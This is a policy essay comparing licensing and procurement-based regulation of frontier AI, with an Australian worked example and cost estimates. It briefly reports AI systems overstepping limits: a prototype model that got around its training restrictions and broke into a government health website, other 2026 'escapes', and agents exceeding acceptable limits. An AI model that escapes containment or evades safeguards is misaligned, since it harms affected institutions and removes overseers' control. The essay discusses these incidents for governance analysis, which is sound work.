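The history of the rating agencies suggests that indirect rules can protect incumbents at least as well. Before 2006 a new agency needed a national reputation to gain recognition, which was hard to build when regulated investors couldn't use its ratings. By the end of 2000 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. Registration later gave new agencies a clearer route to recognition, and about ten are now registered in the United States, but the same three still issue more than 90% of ratings there. Direct supervision therefore doesn't seem to have created their dominance, though it has done little to reduce it.

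An approved list for AI could repeat the mistake of the 1975 rule if it required a long safety record, because only established developers would have one. Kenya should let a new developer qualify by passing a test, even if it has never had a customer.

Regulators could also make it easier for customers to leave. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* summarises papers that the FCA and the Bank of England published in September on using frontier AI for computer security. The papers set no new rules, but they suggest that firms can build their systems in separate parts to depend less on one model and replace it more easily. If Kenyan hospitals did this and the cost of switching fell from $1 million to $200,000 each, removing the largest developer in the earlier example would cost $8 million, less than the $10 million of harm it would prevent. The developer would then have to take the threat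 of removal seriously.

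## Designs that combine a licence with rules on purchases

A government most needs the threat to stop purchases when a developer is abroad, because it can license domestic developers directly. Under a combined design, domestic developers need a licence, and foreign models must meet conditions before businesses can use them. American states treat reinsurers in roughly this way.

If only American developers needed a licence, a foreign competitor could sell an untested model in the United States and save the cost of the tests. Adding a condition on purchases removes that advantage, which would probably make American developers less hostile to being licensed.

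Combining a licence with rules on purchases would still leave foreign developers facing lighter rules than domestic ones on the kind of work that led to this year's worst incidents, because a condition on purchases takes effect only when a developer wants to sell.

### A British version

In 2024, when the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, a research group at Oxford University gathered experts to discuss how the bill should treat foreign companies. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conclusions. Robert Trager, a co-author, had proposed certifying countries the year before.

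Most frontier developers are outside Britain, so a law that covered only British companies would miss most of the danger. But Britain would overreach if it tried to supervise American companies in detail. Caputo and colleagues therefore want Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They suggest that the law should apply to any company, wherever it is based, whose systems could do Britain "substantial and foreseeable" harm.

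That wording is useful because it doesn't depend on a sale. It could cover a developer whose test model attacks a British hospital, even if the developer has no British customers. But a developer could dispute both adjectives. It could say, for example, that it thought the model was safely contained, so nobody could have foreseen the harm. The escapes of 2026 have made that excuse much weaker than it was when the paper appeared.

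If a foreign developer ignored an emergency order, Britain would have to give the order to the cloud hosts and businesses in Britain that used the model. The emergency power is therefore partly a rule on purchases, and it would work faster if the government already knew who used which model.

Caputo and colleagues want the burden to fall on frontier companies, not on the smaller British firms that build on their models. They also suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models. This is sensible because a developer that gives its model away may have little else to gain from cooperating with a regulator.

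Two years later, Britain still has no frontier AI law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in September that the government was considering only narrower measures on national security risks. But the government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026). Such a coalition could eventually provide the foreign assurances that the Oxford design needs and that Britain can't create alone.

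### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. The AI industry would probably provide most of the body's funding.

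The body would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which it would update as models improved. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

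Hassabis writes that the framework "could" apply to models from any country, whether open or closed. If the framework were compulsory, it would act as a licence to release for American developers and as a condition of selling to Americans for foreign ones. Using one test for both groups is simpler than running a licence and a separate approved list, and other countries would find it harder to call the rule protectionist.

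The plan does little about training and internal use. Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November would fill much of that gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants Congress to require tests by government agencies or licensed private testers, and risk assessments that cover internal training and use. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

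Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which suggests that even a willing company finds the longer wait burdensome. A law that joined Amodei's controls on development to Hassabis's test for foreign models would be the most complete combined design so far.

Three American researchers, including Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, have criticised Hassabis's plan. Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026) summarises their article. They worry that a body funded by the companies it tests would write standards to suit those companies. They also warn that testing could reveal secrets valuable to spies, which FINRA never has to handle, and that foreign governments might not trust the results. Their remedies include separating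 standard-writing from testing and giving allied governments a role from the start.

A role for other governments would matter a great deal to countries that use frontier AI but don't develop it. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that no African government would have a say in a body that decided which models reached African markets.

### How far the body has come

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted his proposed global AI watchdog to answer to the American government and to be running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

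Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gave the group's working name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December there was still no confirmed launch. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, but he remains chair of Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy.

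Li (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the work stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies expect the Authority to write rules for testing and incident reports and to certify auditors. They had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the plans may have changed.

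FINRA is powerful because American law makes most brokers join it before they can deal with the public. No law would make developers join the Authority or stop them from releasing models that had failed the tests. Hassabis also wants the Authority to be able to coordinate a slowdown, but competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

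Purchasing rules in other countries could give the Authority some of the force it lacks. If Australia, Canada and Japan let deployers use only models that had passed its tests, developers whose models failed would lose sales. But those countries would then let three American companies set the terms on which competitors entered their markets. They would do better to treat the test results as evidence and decide for themselves which models to allow.

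### Whether it could reach Chinese developers

TechCentral criticises Hassabis for not explaining how a body based in the United States would make Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, submit their models. The body couldn't force them to, but the United States could close its market to any frontier model that hadn't passed. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have to cooperate.

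The threat would work best against a company that sells access to a closed model. Like Gottheimer's bill on Chinese models, it would have little effect on a developer that gives away its weights. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to models, and he released his company's latest model openly.

The body could test an open model without the developer's help by downloading the weights. If the model failed, the government could forbid American cloud companies to host it and software companies to build it into their products. But the body would learn little from the tests about how well the developer protected its unreleased models.

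Closing the market can therefore keep American hospitals and banks from depending on an untested Chinese model, but it can't protect them from an attacker who uses one, so it is only a partial reply to the critics.

During the voluntary stage, developers would not face even the threat of losing customers. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, argues that bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis hopes that companies will value the prestige of the "frontier" label, but a Chinese developer can get that prestige more easily by scoring well on a public benchmark.

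### A worked example: Australia

Australia has many businesses that use AI but no frontier developer, and a recent incident gives it a reason to act. In June, a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a government health statistics website. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

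On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for a law covering frontier AI companies that operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose large penalties. There is no draft law yet, and the government hasn't said exactly which companies the law would cover.

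These duties would apply directly to developers, without a licence. If Australia added an approved list for hospitals, banks and other important deployers, it would face five decisions. The costs given for each are invented for illustration.

**Whose approvals to accept.** No American or European licence exists yet, so for now Australia would be choosing whose evidence to trust. It could use findings from the EU's AI Office, test results from Britain's AI Security Institute and reports from private evaluators. Two laws that California's governor signed in September may make the private reports easier to judge. One sets standards for organisations that verify AI models and the other creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

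Ten officials at A$200,000 each could run the list for A$2 million a year. But nobody abroad has examined every model against one standard, and private evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. Australia could reduce these problems by accepting only part of a foreign body's work, as the NAIC does with Bermuda.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has begun testing frontier systems, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. The institute should check that the model on sale in Australia is the one foreign evaluators examined, rather than repeat all their tests. It should also look for dangers those evaluators have little reason to consider, such as a model's ability to break into software that mainly Australian agencies use.

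Forty testers at A$250,000 each, plus A$5 million for computing, would cost A$15 million a year. Recruiting the testers may be harder than funding them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asking of the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Even a full team could test only the models that developers gave it access to.

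Australia should ask very little of deployers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that a government can ask frontier companies to fix a problem once, or make thousands of requests to intermediaries that lack the necessary expertise. He would still keep rules on how people use AI, just as there are rules for drivers as well as for seatbelts.

The British government's new toolkit for public bodies, described by TLT (2026), covers nine categories of AI risk. A hospital could use something like it to plan how its doctors will work with a model. To comply with the approved list, the hospital would only have to use a listed model and record which one. If 2,000 deployers each spent A$5,000 a year on this, the total cost would be A$10 million a year.

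The list would not cover small businesses and private users. The duties on developers would still give them some protection, which is an advantage over a purchasing rule alone.

**Incident reporting.** The general inbox would be easy to replace with a reporting desk, which six people could staff day and night for about A$1.2 million a year. Deciding what developers must report is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable limits, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. A reasonable rule would require developers to quickly report any case in which a model reached an outside system in Australia without permission, however small the damage, and any serious incident elsewhere.

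Australia would still not hear about incidents that a developer missed or hid. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that a government review has suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This would give companies a strong reason to contain their models properly, but also a reason to say as little as possible after an escape. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement did not mention limits on how the government could use information from incident reports, though the review does recommend exploring ways to protect companies that report. Australia should settle these protections before it creates the crime, for instance by promising not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that sent it.

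If a foreign regulator withdraws an approval because a model is dangerous, Australia should suspend the model too. If the reason is a trade dispute, or the regulator gives no reason, the Australian institute should examine the evidence first. Sometimes there will be no time to decide. After the American export-control order in June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios.

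Australia could require its 500 most important deployers to keep a second model tested and ready. At A$100,000 each, this would cost A$50 million a year, more than the other four measures together. The backups are probably worth the cost, because without them Australia couldn't credibly threaten to remove a large developer.

But the backup might come from another American company, and a similar order could take it away too. A data centre in Sydney wouldn't necessarily help. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the substantial computing infrastructure in Britain. An open model on a hospital's own computers would be safer from a foreign order but might be less capable.

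These measures would probably not have prevented the June breach, which happened while OpenAI was training a model that no Australian had bought. Australia could have fined OpenAI afterwards and might have learned of the breach sooner. Australia would have needed the American government's help to have a regulator check the company's containment before training began.

The table compares the designs, assuming each law is well drafted. The combined design has two rows because a country without a frontier developer has nobody to license at home.

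| Design | Coverage | Information | Power to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: a licence to develop and release | Training, internal use and release by developers at home; no foreign models | The regulator can demand test results and incident logs before it gives permission | Can forbid a training run or a launch at home |
| Indirect: accredited procurement | Models that deployers use, from any country; developers' internal practice only through listing conditions | Deployers' records, plus what developers disclose to get listed | Can end lawful use by deployers, if they have an alternative |
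| Combined, in a country with frontier developers | Everything above; foreign training only through conditions on access to the market | Full access at home; its own tests and foreign reports for other models | Can stop development at home and close the market to foreign models, but cannot recall copies |
| Combined, in a country without them | Models that deployers use, sales to the public and incidents that reach the country; foreign training only through conditions on access to the market | Its own tests, deployers' records, incident reports and whatever foreign regulators share | Can fine companies that do business there and end sales; needs the home regulator to stop training |
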